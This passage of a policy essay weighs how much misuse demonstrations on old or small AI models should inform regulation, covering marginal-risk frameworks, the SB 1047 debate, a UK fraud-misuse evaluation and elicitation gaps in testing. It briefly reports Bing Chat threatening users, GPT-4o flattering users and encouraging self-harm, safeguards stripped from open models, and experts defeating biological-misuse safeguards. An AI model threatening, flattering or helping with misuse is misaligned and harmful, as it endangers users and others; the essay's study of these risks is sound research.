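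Holders of this view also think that delay usually does more harm than haste. *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (2025) argues that in highly interconnected systems the harms of waiting often multiply, while the burdens of acting early often only add up. If a harm doubles every month, waiting three months makes it eight times as large, whereas introducing a safeguard three months too soon adds three months of compliance. How well this applies depends on the misuse. A pathogen released by an attacker could spread this way, but losses from AI-written scams may simply rise with the number of scams.

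The forecasts behind the 2023 demonstrations have held up fairly well. Gopal and colleagues expected future open models to spread the ability to acquire biological weapons "no matter how robustly safeguarded" they were. Bommasani and colleagues report that in April 2025 OpenAI described its models as on the cusp of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats. A month later, Anthropic added safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model needed them. These were companies' judgements about their own models and don't establish that any novice could have succeeded. But they suggest that lawmakers who dismissed the concern in 2023 because the models were weak would have had less than two years to reconsider.

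However, anyone who expected AI to keep improving could have made much the same forecast without an experiment. The demonstrations also showed that the models could already provide the relevant information and that their safeguards did not reliably withhold it.

Some AI developers accept part of this argument. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) concedes that precautions based on limited evidence are more likely to be counterproductive, but rejects waiting for conclusive evidence where the harm would be severe. It would defer other risks until more is known, partly because AI abilities do not usually jump when the resources behind them grow steadily. If that is right, models only slightly weaker than the dangerous one should give some warning, and lawmakers would have less need to rely on much older models.

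### What the available evidence leaves out

In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) give a different reason for acting early. They consider evidence indispensable but argue that the existing evidence is biased, so a policy that relies only on it will neglect some risks. They were responding to politicians, investors and researchers who wanted to postpone major commitments until the evidence was stronger, a position that appears in *A Path for Science- and Evidence-Based AI Policy*.

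Selective disclosure is one source of bias. In early 2023, users found that Microsoft's new Bing Chat sometimes turned aggressive and threatened them. Microsoft patched the problem but never published a report on its cause, which other researchers could have learned from. Developers have the same incentive to withhold evidence of misuse. They know the most about their strongest models, while outsiders often have to test whatever they can download. If lawmakers accepted only evidence from frontier models, the companies facing regulation would control much of that evidence.

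Researchers also study what they can measure. Developers can fairly easily train a language model not to make openly hostile statements about a social group, but Casper and colleagues cite research in which models trained this way still expressed subtler biases. Effects on society are even harder to reproduce in a laboratory. Unprecedented harms have no record at all, and a run of good results can be misleading. The space shuttle Challenger had flown nine successful missions before it exploded in 1986, and those successes contributed to engineers neglecting safety warnings.

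Researchers' interests may add to the problem. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Meta were among the 20 organisations with the most papers at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, in 2023. *Smokescreen* (Hiscott, 2025) cites a study of 100 prominent AI papers, only 2% of which mentioned any negative potential of the technology.

These biases are a good reason not to treat a lack of frontier evidence as reassuring, but they don't make a weak demonstration stronger. Measurability may even favour such studies, because counting how often a small open model answers harmful requests is much easier than finding out whether the answers would help a criminal. The literature could easily contain too much of the first kind of evidence. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* concerns standards of evidence in general and does not defend tests on outdated models.

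### Process rules and substantive rules

Casper and colleagues distinguish substantive rules, which limit what developers can do with their AI systems, from process rules, which limit how developers go about it. In the food industry, a ban on an ingredient is substantive, while a requirement to print nutrition facts is a process rule. They accept that limited scientific understanding can be a legitimate, though not necessarily decisive, reason to postpone substantive rules. They conclude the opposite about process rules, because such rules produce the missing knowledge.

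They list 15 goals for this kind of regulation. Governments could set up institutes to study AI risks, protect whistleblowers, and require developers to register frontier models, commission independent risk assessments, report serious incidents and document their security measures. Courts could compare one developer's documentation with that of its peers. By their count, the European Union had fully adopted nine of the 15 measures by February 2025 and the United States only one, a government AI safety institute.

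Much of the list concerns documentation because companies otherwise have a reason not to write dangers down. Casper and colleagues quote legal advice warning that an engineer's email about a design flaw could later help someone suing the company. A mandatory record open to courts and the public would reverse the incentive, since a developer would look bad if its precautions were worse than its competitors'. Lawmakers who demand too much proof of danger before requiring reports can therefore keep that proof from emerging, because nobody has to report.

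A weak demonstration might justify a process rule, such as a reporting duty, but not a substantive one, such as a ban on releasing certain models. A rule is worth adopting if *p* × *B* > *C*, where *p* is the probability that the danger is real, *B* is the harm the rule would prevent if it is, and *C* is the rule's cost. Suppose, with invented figures, that the ban would prevent harm worth 1,000 units and cost 200. It would be worthwhile only if *p* were above 20%. If the reporting duty would prevent harm worth 100 units and cost 2, it would be worthwhile if *p* were above 2%. A demonstration that raised *p* from 1% to 5% would therefore justify the reporting duty but not the ban.

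Casper and colleagues' own argument relies even less on demonstrations. They describe their measures as "risk-agnostic", meaning they do not presuppose any particular danger, and they treat the lack of evidence as a reason to adopt them. If they are right, registration and incident reporting can be justified without a test on an old model. Such a test would be more useful for deciding what assessors should examine first.

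They also answer two objections to their list. The first is that the measures would burden developers. They reply that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had already publicly committed to the most demanding ones, such as risk assessments, though that is little evidence of how much the measures would burden smaller companies. The second is that reporting duties would lead to restrictions. They reply that policymakers would add restrictions only if the information persuaded them to, which is how evidence-based policy should work.

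The two types of rule are harder to separate than the food example suggests. Requiring an independent evaluation before a model's release, as the MIT team proposed in 2023, looks like a process rule. But if the developer also needs the evaluator's approval, the rule can stop a release and so needs stronger evidence.

### The comparison with tobacco and fossil fuels

Casper and colleagues see a precedent for calls to wait in the "Deny and Delay Playbook", their name for tactics that industries used in disputes over tobacco, acid rain, the ozone layer and climate change. They print three unattributed appeals for more evidence and invite readers to guess the sources, which are a doctor's 1965 testimony to Congress about tobacco, a 1990 paper against climate action, and a 2024 letter by members of Congress opposing SB 1047. The appeals are strikingly similar, but an honest sceptic could easily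 use the same words as a paid one.

Tobacco and oil companies have publicly cast doubt on dangers that their own research supported. Bommasani and colleagues describe a 1954 American Cancer Society study that found a 52% higher death rate among smokers. Tobacco companies had confirmed the danger in their own research but publicly stressed uncertainty, and the first federal regulation, a one-line warning on cigarette packs, came only in 1966. Researchers at the oil company ExxonMobil modelled future global warming with 63% to 83% accuracy while the company publicly called such projections uncertain or speculative.

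AI companies, like tobacco companies, may know more about their products than they disclose, and this similarity supports disclosure rules and independent checks. But the tobacco companies' demand for more proof was indefensible largely because many outside studies had already measured harm in smokers. A misuse demonstration on a superseded model does not measure harm, and it does not test a current product.

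The ozone layer is a closer parallel. Casper and colleagues quote a history of the ozone dispute, according to which scientists predicted the damage before anyone detected it, and their prediction prompted people to look for it. The European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* dates the first clear warning about CFCs, the chemicals responsible, to 1974. A demonstration on a weak model could be useful in a similar way if it leads to tests on current systems.

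AI companies also differ from tobacco companies in that some of their leaders publicise the risks. Hiscott offers the cynical interpretation that they exaggerate the danger so that regulators will depend on them for solutions. Bommasani and colleagues say they are not suggesting that frontier AI companies share the motives of the tobacco and oil industries.

*Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,664 public comments on 40 US federal AI proposals and requests for information for signs of "information capture", in which companies gain control over regulators through the volume and complexity of the information they supply. For comments of equal length, businesses supplied less evidence than other commenters, while universities, civil society groups and government bodies cited significantly more research and legal sources. Tran and colleagues found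 little support for the idea that companies capture regulators through comments alone. The study doesn't rule out influence through lobbying or research funding, and a company that wants to spread doubt may not need many citations.

### Small models as a risk in themselves

A separate argument for acting on weak models does not depend on predictions about stronger ones. Anyone can run a small open-weight model on their own equipment, without a company monitoring its use. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) notes that developers cannot tell when someone has removed such a model's safeguards. Users can also remove any built-in marking that identifies its output as AI-generated.

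Some of the harm is already happening. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) report in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that modified open-weight image generators have become the most common tools for creating synthetic child sexual abuse material. People have also altered thousands of open text models to disable their safeguards. An image generator doesn't need to be a frontier model to cause this harm, so evidence from the modified models is directly relevant to rules about them.

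The same paper compares two OpenAI models to show how much control a developer gives up by releasing a model's weights. When a 2025 update made the closed model GPT-4o excessively flattering and prone to encouraging self-harm, OpenAI restored the previous version. It cannot do this with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with more than 3 million downloads a month. Bengio and colleagues add that small increases in marginal risk can add up to a substantial increase over time, which evaluators might miss if they assess each release on its own.

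Restricting small models would also have drawbacks. *Democratizing AI with Small Language Models* (2026) acknowledges that running models locally lowers barriers to misuse, but points out that it also lets institutions keep control of their sensitive data and serves places that cannot afford to run frontier models. A less restrictive measure is staged release, in which developers offer limited access first and watch for unexpected uses before publishing the weights.

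This argument covers only harms that a small model can help cause. Evidence that small models can produce abusive images is no reason to think they could help cause a pandemic. *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) reports that open models have been closing the gap with the leading closed ones, so the two arguments may converge.

### Objections and replies

Critics argue that some warnings would have been issued whatever the experiment showed. If a model's success proves the danger and its failure only means that the next model might succeed, the experiment has tested nothing. The essay *Propaganda or Science* traced the biological-risk citations in a policy paper calling for a ban on powerful open models and found an "illusion of evidence". Apart from statements by Anthropic based on unpublished data, the citations ultimately rested on one experiment without a control group.

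A demonstration's success is evidence of a serious danger only to the extent that success is more likely if the danger is real than if it isn't. Suppose, using invented figures, that a lawmaker puts the chance of a serious danger at 20%. If the demonstration would succeed 95% of the time with a real danger and 90% of the time without one, its success should raise the estimate only to about 21%. If the 90% were 30% instead, the estimate should rise to about 44%. A dramatic transcript may therefore deserve little weight if the demonstration would probably have succeeded without a real danger.

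Researchers can answer this objection by designing studies that could produce reassuring results and stating in advance what those results would be. Gopal and colleagues' comparison met part of this standard, because it could have found that the version of Llama 2 without safeguards was no more helpful than the original. Transformer recommends a similar approach to policy, called if-then commitments, under which developers must introduce specified protections if a model shows a specified ability. An early demonstration could suggest which ability to watch for, and tests on each new model would determine whether the protections apply.

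Some people who consider AI extremely dangerous also worry that false alarms may damage credibility. *The Lemoine Effect*, an essay on If Anyone Builds It, the companion website to a book on AI risk, is named after Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer who faced ridicule for claiming that one of the company's chatbots was sentient. According to the essay, the most easily alarmed people raise each AI concern too early, others rightly dismiss it, and society has already learned to ignore the warning by the time the technology improves. This is plausible, but the essay's evidence is anecdotal, with no measurement of whether early warnings make later ones less persuasive.

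Defenders of precaution reply that harmful false alarms are rare. Hansen and Tickner, in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, examined 88 cases that critics had described as regulatory overreaction and confirmed only four as false alarms: the US response to swine flu in 1976, saccharin, food irradiation and a disease of corn. About a third of the 88 turned out to be real risks, and the evidence on another third was still unsettled. The four mistakes did mainly economic harm, although the swine flu response also led to some deaths.

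But four out of 88 does not measure how often warnings turn out to be false, because Hansen and Tickner counted a case only if authorities had introduced regulation and later science gave high confidence that the suspected risk did not exist. They excluded alarms that led to no regulation, which are the most relevant to the Lemoine effect. Their study is better evidence that critics exaggerate the number of mistaken regulations than that weak warnings are harmless.

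Researchers can limit the damage to their credibility by not overstating what a model can do. Esvelt's forecast during the SB 1047 debate, for example, acknowledged the limits of existing models and gave a range of years, so people can check it later. A researcher who says a chatbot already makes pandemics easy will lose credibility when no pandemic occurs, even if the underlying concern is sound.

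A rule based on an old demonstration may also cover the wrong models. The MIT team's proposed evaluations would have applied only to models above a certain size. Bommasani and colleagues describe how developers have since improved models by using more computing power when the model answers, as well as during training. The computing power needed to build a model of a given ability has also fallen. A rule based on size could therefore miss a small but capable model. Casper and colleagues defend using cost and computing power as thresholds for process rules, arguing that a badly set threshold merely causes some companies unnecessary paperwork. Their argument doesn't address the risk that a threshold will miss a dangerous model.

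Governments can respond too narrowly to a warning, as happened with the early internet. In 1988 the Morris worm, a graduate student's self-copying program, compromised between 5% and 10% of all connected machines within a day. According to Bommasani and colleagues, the authorities prosecuted the student, but policymakers focused on individual incidents and left the underlying weaknesses in place. For AI, Bommasani and colleagues recommend that lawmakers be able to change both a threshold's value and the quantity it measures.

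## The view that a demonstration must show added risk

People who judge misuse by marginal risk want to know what the participants in the Llama 2 study would have found with a search engine alone. If the participants would have found nearly all of the same information, the model added little risk, and restricting it would barely hinder an attacker.

On this view, a model adds risk if it saves a criminal weeks of work or lets someone without training do what used to take an expert, even if the harm itself is not new. But better information helps an attacker only if information is what the attacker lacks. In biology the main obstacles may be practical, and two studies from early 2024 found that language models gave people no significant advantage over internet access alone.

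### Six steps for assessing marginal risk

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, turned this comparison into a procedure by adapting a method that computer security specialists use to analyse threats. They wrote about open-weight models and asked how much misuse these add beyond closed models or older technology such as web search. Their procedure has six steps:

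1. Threat identification: researchers name the misuse, who would attempt it and with what resources.
2. Existing risk: they establish how much of this harm already occurs without open models.
3. Existing defences: they describe what already limits the harm, such as spam filters or criminal law.
4. Evidence of marginal risk: they show what open models add, given the existing risk and defences. An AI-written phishing email adds little if the usual filters catch it.
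5. Ease of defence: they consider how defenders could respond to the added risk, including by using AI themselves.
6. Uncertainty and assumptions: they state what their conclusion depends on, such as a forecast of how quickly models will improve.

A typical misuse demonstration covers the first step and part of the fourth. It shows that a model can produce something harmful, but not whether criminals already have an equivalent or whether existing defences would stop them.

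### The review of seven studies

Kapoor and colleagues applied the steps to seven published studies, one for each of seven kinds of misuse, and found six of them incomplete. Four offered no evidence of marginal risk and two offered only partial evidence.

The Llama 2 study fully completed only the first step. It partly covered existing defences, discussing immunity to old influenza strains and the small number of scientists able to assemble the virus, but left out controls on raw materials and DNA synthesis machines. A 2023 study of AI-written phishing emails did not examine whether the emails would get past email services' protections. Another 2023 study showed that AI could make propaganda cheaper to write, but omitted the cost of distributing it, which Kapoor and colleagues thought was probably the larger expense.

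The one complete analysis was a 2023 study by Thiel and colleagues of computer-generated child sexual abuse material. They found that photorealistic computer-generated images made up less than 1% of the abuse material on the forums they examined, and that most of the computer-generated material came from Stable Diffusion, a family of open image models. They also described how such images add to the existing harm, including by making more work for investigators trying to find real victims, and assessed the weaknesses of several defences. The standard could therefore be met in 2023, even for a harm whose computer-generated form was still rare.

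Kapoor and colleagues cautioned that an incomplete analysis is not necessarily flawed. They concluded only that the six studies, on their own, did not show that open models had increased the risk to society. They picked one study per kind of misuse, so "six of seven" is not an estimate for the whole field. Some of the reviewers worked for organisations that release or host open models, including Meta and Hugging Face, and so had an interest in the outcome, but they published their reasons for every score.

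The review covers the literature up to February 2024, and researchers have since filled some of the gaps. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) explains how to estimate how risky a scenario would be without language models, using historical frequencies, past cases and expert review, and then estimate how much risk the models add. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) does this for attacks ranging from phishing to ransomware against small businesses. These papers supply the missing baseline, although many of the numbers are expert estimates. In *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don’t Capture Real-World Risk*, Lukošiūtė and Swanda (2025) say researchers should also ask whether criminals would adopt a model and how much damage they could do with it. The frontier models they tested usually complied with requests for help with cyberattacks but gave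 only moderately accurate answers.

### Software flaws and intimate images

Kapoor and colleagues analyzed two kinds of misuse in detail and reached opposite conclusions. One was automated vulnerability detection, in which an attacker uses a model to look for flaws in software. The other was non-consensual intimate imagery, which here means sexual images of real people, digitally altered without their consent.

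Kapoor and colleagues judged the marginal risk of attackers using open models to find software flaws to be low. Attackers had automated tools for this long before language models. Defenders use the same tools, have better access to their own systems, and can pay outsiders to report flaws. Kapoor and colleagues knew of no evidence that criminals had successfully used open models to find flaws. They also doubted that closed models were much safer, because looking for flaws is ordinary work for a security engineer and a provider can't easily tell who is asking. When they showed ChatGPT and Llama 2 the same faulty code, both models identified the problem.

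People had also long made altered sexual images with Photoshop, and a Telegram bot had produced more than 100,000 sexualised images of women using older techniques. But open image models could be adapted to depict a particular person, and once somebody had shared the adapted model, people without technical skill could use it. Closed services could enforce guardrails against such images, but users of open models could easily get around them. The models also ran on ordinary laptops and phones, so nobody could withdraw them. Kapoor and colleagues concluded that the marginal risk was considerable and that defence would be hard. They thought it more practical to act against the adapted models and the distribution of the images.

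Older tools existed in both cases, so the fact that criminals could already do something isn't enough to show that a new model adds no risk. The cases differed in whether the new models brought in less skilled offenders and whether defenders benefited too. The low rating for vulnerability detection also assumed that the balance between attackers and defenders would not shift dramatically as models improved. That rating applied to the models of early 2024, and applying it to today's much stronger ones requires repeating the analysis.

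### The demand for evidence in the SB 1047 debate

Bommasani, Arora and colleagues (2024), a group that included several of the same researchers, published *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* five days before Governor Newsom vetoed California's SB 1047 in September 2024. They wrote that if lawmakers pursue "highly committal policy", a phrase they did not define, the evidence of risk should meet a high standard. They recommended marginal-risk studies for a broad range of harms, from scams to biological weapons.

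Casper and colleagues treat this statement as a call to postpone regulation, but in it Bommasani and colleagues also supported some early measures. They wanted more transparency from developers and suggested that a registry of capable models might help. Martin Casado, a partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, took a stricter position in the firm's *Base AI Policy on Evidence, Not Existential Angst*, arguing that governments should depart from existing regulation only "once we understand the marginal risks of AI relative to existing computer systems". Under that rule, a lack of research would be enough to block new regulation.

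On August 7, 2024, Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House Science Committee, wrote about SB 1047 to Scott Wiener, the state senator behind the bill. She claimed that there was "little scientific evidence" that advanced models would cause mass casualties or help create weapons, and cited Kapoor and colleagues' review in a footnote (House Science Committee Democrats, 2024). She also cited a federal report that recommended monitoring open-weight models rather than restricting them at that time.

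The footnote supports a narrower claim, because Kapoor and colleagues found that the research was insufficient to determine the marginal risk of open models, not that the risk was low. Lofgren also applied the standard unevenly. In the letter, she described misinformation as a risk with "ample evidence", but the disinformation study in the same review was among those that offered no evidence of marginal risk. Wiener disputed several of Lofgren's claims four days later in *Response to Your Letter Regarding California Senate Bill 1047* (2024), and described innovation and public safety as complementary goals.

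The veto itself did not mention marginal risk. Newsom (2024), in *SB 1047 Veto Message*, objected to a solution "not informed by an empirical trajectory analysis of AI systems and capabilities". Running the same test on several generations of models could show a trend, so it would come much closer to such an analysis than one demonstration on one model. Newsom also complained that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, although smaller, specialised ones might be equally dangerous. If so, demonstrations on small models are directly relevant to what a law should cover.

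Congresswoman Lofgren welcomed the veto and repeated that any framework for AI risk should rest on empirical data (House Science Committee Democrats, *Ranking Member Lofgren Commends Governor Newsom for Veto*, 2024).

### The British fraud study

The UK's AI Security Institute has tested AI models against web search. In *A Multi-Turn Framework for Evaluating AI Misuse in Fraud and Cybercrime Scenarios*, Mai, Gausen and colleagues (2026) examined romance scams, impersonation of chief executives and identity theft. With advice from police and policy experts, they wrote sequences of 12 requests that followed each crime from planning to expansion. They varied the criminal's apparent skill and whether the requests revealed a criminal purpose, and ran 20,088 evaluations on 14 models.

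Another AI model graded each answer from 1 to 6 on two scales. "Actionability" measured whether the answer gave a criminal usable material, with a 4 meaning it was ready for immediate use. "Information access" measured whether the answer went beyond a basic web search. On actionability, 88.5% of answers scored 1 or 2, meaning the tested model refused or offered only generic information. On information access, 67.5% were no better than a basic search. The share scoring 4 or more was 5.6% for actionability and 7.5% for information access.

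The models were much closer to the frontier than those in the 2023 demonstrations. Five were Anthropic models, the newest of them Claude Sonnet 4.5. The others were OpenAI's o4-mini and a version of it with web search, xAI's Grok-3 and Grok-4, four Mistral models, and Meta's Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters. The Llama model and one of the Mistral models were "uncensored" versions, with their safeguards removed through further training. Mai and colleagues tested no Google model, and o4-mini was one of OpenAI's smaller models. All 14 are older than Claude Fable 5, so the results apply to AI systems of 2024 and 2025, not the current frontier.

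The uncensored Llama, one of the smallest models in the study, gave the most usable help. When the requests concealed their purpose, its average actionability score was 3.26, compared with 1.45 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. *An evaluation framework for AI misuse in fraud and cybercrime*, the AI Security Institute's summary of the study, concludes that "safety alignment, not capability level, determines misuse risk". This goes somewhat beyond the evidence, because Mai and colleagues did not test the strongest models with their safeguards removed. Among the models that can reason before answering, longer reasoning was associated with more helpful answers, so capability may matter too.

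The summary also attributes almost all the ready-to-use material to open-weight models with weakened or missing safeguards. The paper's figures suggest that it came from a wider range of models. The two uncensored models produced such material in 22.5% of their answers, but they seem to have given only about 6% of all answers, because the team ran most of the Anthropic and OpenAI models at several reasoning settings. On those numbers, the two models account for roughly a quarter of the ready-to-use material. Other weakly protected open models may have produced part of the rest.

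Experts in the study judged what a search engine would have found, but nobody ran the searches for comparison, a weakness that Mai and colleagues acknowledge. They also tried only simple jailbreaks and tested only text, although much reported AI fraud involves images and video. The study is therefore good evidence that these models, as companies offered them, gave limited help to a fraudster who made little effort, but it doesn't show how much help a determined fraudster could get.

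The team also did not test whether the material would deceive anyone. They cite another study in which AI-written phishing emails fooled 11% of older volunteers. To estimate marginal risk from that figure, researchers would also need to know how many volunteers fall for phishing emails written by people.

### A baseline that keeps rising

Critics of the marginal-risk view point out that the result depends on what a model is compared with. If researchers compare each new model with the best one already available, every release can pass even as risk gradually builds up, which Bengio and colleagues warn about.

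Suppose fraud costs a country 100 units a year, and a regulator accepts any model that adds no more than 3 units to the level just before its release. If 20 models each add exactly 3, all pass and annual losses reach 160. The second model would have failed if the regulator had measured against the original 100. If the regulator allowed a 3% increase each time instead of 3 units, losses would reach about 181, because the permitted increase would grow with the harm. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) recommends stating increases in absolute terms for a related reason: a 5% rise in heart attack deaths is far worse than a 5% rise in shark attack deaths.

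The forum post *Marginal Risk is BS* observes that a developer can also make each increase in risk look small by releasing models in smaller steps. If ten companies each add only 1% in a month, the total risk still rises by about 10%.

Several companies' safety policies already allow the baseline for judging risk to change. Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, found that at least six of the 13 organisations with published safety frameworks referred, explicitly or implicitly, to risk relative to competitors' models. OpenAI's framework, for example, let the company relax its safeguards if a rival released a similarly dangerous model without comparable protection. The conditions included that the change must not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm and that OpenAI's safeguards must stay stronger than the rival's.

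The argument for such policies is that criminals can simply use the rival's model. Williams and colleagues reply that this holds for misuse only if criminals know about the weaker model, can easily switch to it, and gain nothing from using both models together. They doubt these conditions usually hold. They also find it hard to imagine an airline persuading a regulator to relax its safety rules because a competitor had killed more passengers.

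Supporters of the marginal-risk view can answer that this objection applies to one baseline, not to making comparisons. Kapoor and colleagues allow several baselines, including technology that existed before the models. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* found that developers did not consistently specify which kind they used, and recommends that they do. With a fixed baseline, such as the technology of 2023, small increases in risk would show up as they accumulated.

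The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, notes that a fixed baseline could handicap a company whose competitors proceed with weaker safeguards. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) nevertheless rejects comparisons between successive open-weight releases as "a slippery slope, and bad risk management policy".

The right baseline depends on the decision. A company deciding whether to release one more model may reasonably ask how much risk that model adds to the risk from those already available. A legislature deciding whether to regulate AI needs to know how much risk all the models together have added, so a comparison with older tools, such as search engines, suits it better. A demonstration that finds "no added risk" compared with last year's open models could mislead lawmakers, since both generations might be far more helpful for misuse than a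 search engine.

### Low added risk and the next model

Finding little added risk in one model doesn't establish that its successor will add as little. The sixth step is for researchers to state their assumptions about future models, but it includes no method for forecasting. Mai and colleagues cite Anthropic's 2025 account of disrupting the first reported espionage campaign orchestrated by AI. That account appeared less than two years after Kapoor and colleagues rated the risk from vulnerability detection as low. Anthropic's models are closed, so the campaign is little evidence about open models, but it does show how quickly a judgement about AI and computer security can need revision.

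Bommasani and colleagues anticipated this problem in their 2024 statement. They accepted that much more powerful and risky models would probably emerge soon, and called for an early-warning system that would combine laboratory tests with reports of actual misuse. They also proposed a "blueprint" that would match possible findings, such as a specified ability or a demonstrated harm, to policy responses. People who disagree about how fast AI will improve could then still agree on how to respond to a particular finding. Transformer noted that the blueprint resembles if-then commitments.

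This is a good answer if somebody tests each new model and lawmakers have agreed in advance which result would trigger a rule. The 2024 statement offered milestones for researchers but no legal duty to run the tests. For open-weight models, the tests would also have to happen before release. Even then, Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that their framework cannot determine whether to release a model, because it does not weigh the added risk against the benefits or cover unforeseen dangers.

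## The view that only full-strength tests of current systems can inform policy

A study can have a proper comparison group and still mislead lawmakers if the model was old or the researchers elicited too little of its capability. Esvelt raised the problem of old models with California legislators when discussing the two null results from early 2024. Some evaluators apply the same reasoning to every test. They hold that a result applies only to the model and configuration tested, so policy needs tests of current models, with strong elicitation and the safeguards that companies deploy.

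### What a weak test misses

The argument rests on the elicitation gap, which is the difference between what a model can do and what a particular test gets it to do. According to the *Frontier AI Trends Report* from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), staff spent two weeks improving the instructions, tools and other software around a leading model. The model stayed the same, but its success rate on a set of computer-security tasks rose by nearly 10 percentage points. With the best software, it also matched its performance with a basic set-up using only about 13% as many tokens (the word fragments that a model reads and writes).

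Most tests also cap the number of tokens a model can use. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen et al., 2026) raised these caps for six Anthropic and OpenAI models released between May 2025 and March 2026. It also let each model summarise its earlier work when its context window filled up, and submit answers repeatedly. Scores rose much more on some benchmarks than on others.

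| Benchmark | Usual cap (tokens) | Raised cap (tokens) | Average gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench (computer tasks) | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medicine) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

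The FrontierMath figure is rough because McFadyen and colleagues used only 12 problems and the gains varied widely between models. Models had less room to gain on TerminalBench and SWE-Bench Pro because testers already give them large budgets on those benchmarks.

According to AISI's *More compute, more capability*, the gains are likely larger because longer tasks need more tokens. In software and computer security, a model uses thousands of tokens on a task that takes a person a minute, millions on an hour-long task and billions on a week-long task. With a cap of one million tokens, a model would fail many hour-long tasks even if it had the ability to complete them.

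In AISI's computer security tests, raising the cap from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased the length of task that one recent model could complete 80% of the time from about 40 minutes to about four hours. Task length here is the time a skilled person would need. Newer models benefited most, so the low cap also understated the rate of progress. The trend for models released over the past year was about 60% steeper at the higher cap. In AISI's simulated network attacks, raising the budget tenfold brought gains of up to 59% without requiring particular technical skill from the operator.

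Other kinds of misuse may show smaller gains. McFadyen and colleagues counted a run as successful if any submitted answer was right, and in half the runs they told the model whether each answer was correct. In the runs without this feedback, success rates fell on most benchmarks when they counted only the first or last answer. A hacker can often see whether an attack has worked, but someone without scientific training may be unable to tell which of five laboratory plans is correct. AISI also thinks extra computing may help less where feedback is missing, late or unreliable.

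The elicitation gap mainly undermines reassuring results, since a success in a weak test still shows that the model can do at least that much. Lawmakers who ignored all weak tests would therefore discard some sound evidence of danger. A success is weaker evidence about later models, because AISI found that newer models did worse than their predecessors on roughly 10% to 30% of tasks, even though they did better overall.

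The strict view calls for two tests, one of the model without safeguards and one of the product as the company offers it. AISI compared two leading systems released six months apart and found that an expert needed 10 minutes to defeat the biological-misuse safeguards of one and more than seven hours to defeat those of the other. Protection also varied between types of request on the same system, and more capable models were not reliably better protected. A jailbreak of one company's chatbot is therefore weak evidence about another company's, even if both are current.

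How much elicitation is enough depends on the attacker. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) grades developers' safety policies partly on whether their elicitation would match the efforts of likely attackers. One policy scored 75% on this point because it linked elicitation to attackers' resources but gave little detail about what those resources were. McFadyen and colleagues note that high-budget results are informative about well-resourced attackers and low-budget results about poorer ones. A full-strength test could therefore exaggerate what a lone scammer can do today, although falling prices may later bring the same ability within reach. AISI also warns that too large a budget pays for tokens that don't improve the estimate.

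### What the *Frontier Lag* audit found

Most academic studies fall short of this standard. For the September 2026 version of *Frontier Lag*, Gringras and Misha Salahshoor searched a research catalogue for language-model papers published between January 2022 and April 2026. An AI model selected 18,574 of the 112,303 candidates as having tested a named language model on an applied task and reported a numerical result.

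Gringras and Salahshoor measured each paper's distance from the frontier with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which the research group Epoch AI compiles from many benchmarks. The index estimates benchmark difficulty and model ability together, so it can compare models tested on different benchmarks. Epoch sets the scale by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet 130 points and GPT-5 150 points, and only the differences between scores are meaningful.

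For each paper, the gap is the score of the best model publicly available at the time of the test minus the score of the highest-scoring model the paper tested. The median gap was 10.45 points across the 12,668 papers for which it could be calculated. For comparison, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and the later, higher-tier Claude Opus 4.5 are 7.9 points apart. About 17% of the papers tested the best model available.

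The gap between the models researchers used and the frontier grew by 4.07 points a year. Researchers were moving to newer models, but the frontier rose faster, by about 12.5 points a year.

The size of the gap is much less certain than its existence, because most papers don't state when the researchers ran their tests. Gringras and Salahshoor could check 4,757 full texts for a test date, and only 18.4% gave one. For the others, they assumed that testing took place 180 days before publication. Assuming no delay raised the median gap to 14.84 points, and assuming a year lowered it to 3.83. Among the 746 papers that stated a date and tested a model with a score, the median gap was 3.52 points. That figure doesn't depend on assumed dates, but researchers who report their dates may also choose models more carefully, so it may not represent the other papers.

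The median gap was 12.63 points for journal articles and 2.91 for preprints. Preprints usually appear sooner after testing than journal articles do, so assuming a 180-day delay between testing and publication for both probably makes preprints look closer to the frontier than they were and journal articles further away. Median gaps also varied by field, from 3.09 points in scientific reasoning to 12.63 in education.

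### Age, tier and unreported settings

Gringras and Salahshoor distinguish three ways a paper can fall short of the frontier: it may test an old model, test a weaker version of a current model, or not report the settings.

In 2025, the best model in 810 of 8,775 papers was GPT-3.5 or older, although most of these papers specified only "ChatGPT" and Gringras and Salahshoor had to assume the version. When they instead assigned each unspecified "ChatGPT" a model according to the test date, the median gap across all papers fell from 10.45 to 9.01 points.

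A difference in tier arises when researchers test a cheaper model, such as GPT-4o mini, although its developer has released a stronger one, such as GPT-4o, at about the same time. In the 4,014 papers where this applied, the median difference was 12.63 points, but this figure is sensitive to one release date. The audit counted two models as siblings only if they were released within 90 days of each other, and 2,588 of the papers involved GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4, which the audit's data placed exactly 90 days apart. OpenAI dates GPT-4's release one day earlier. Using that date excludes the pair and lowers the median to 8.54 points.

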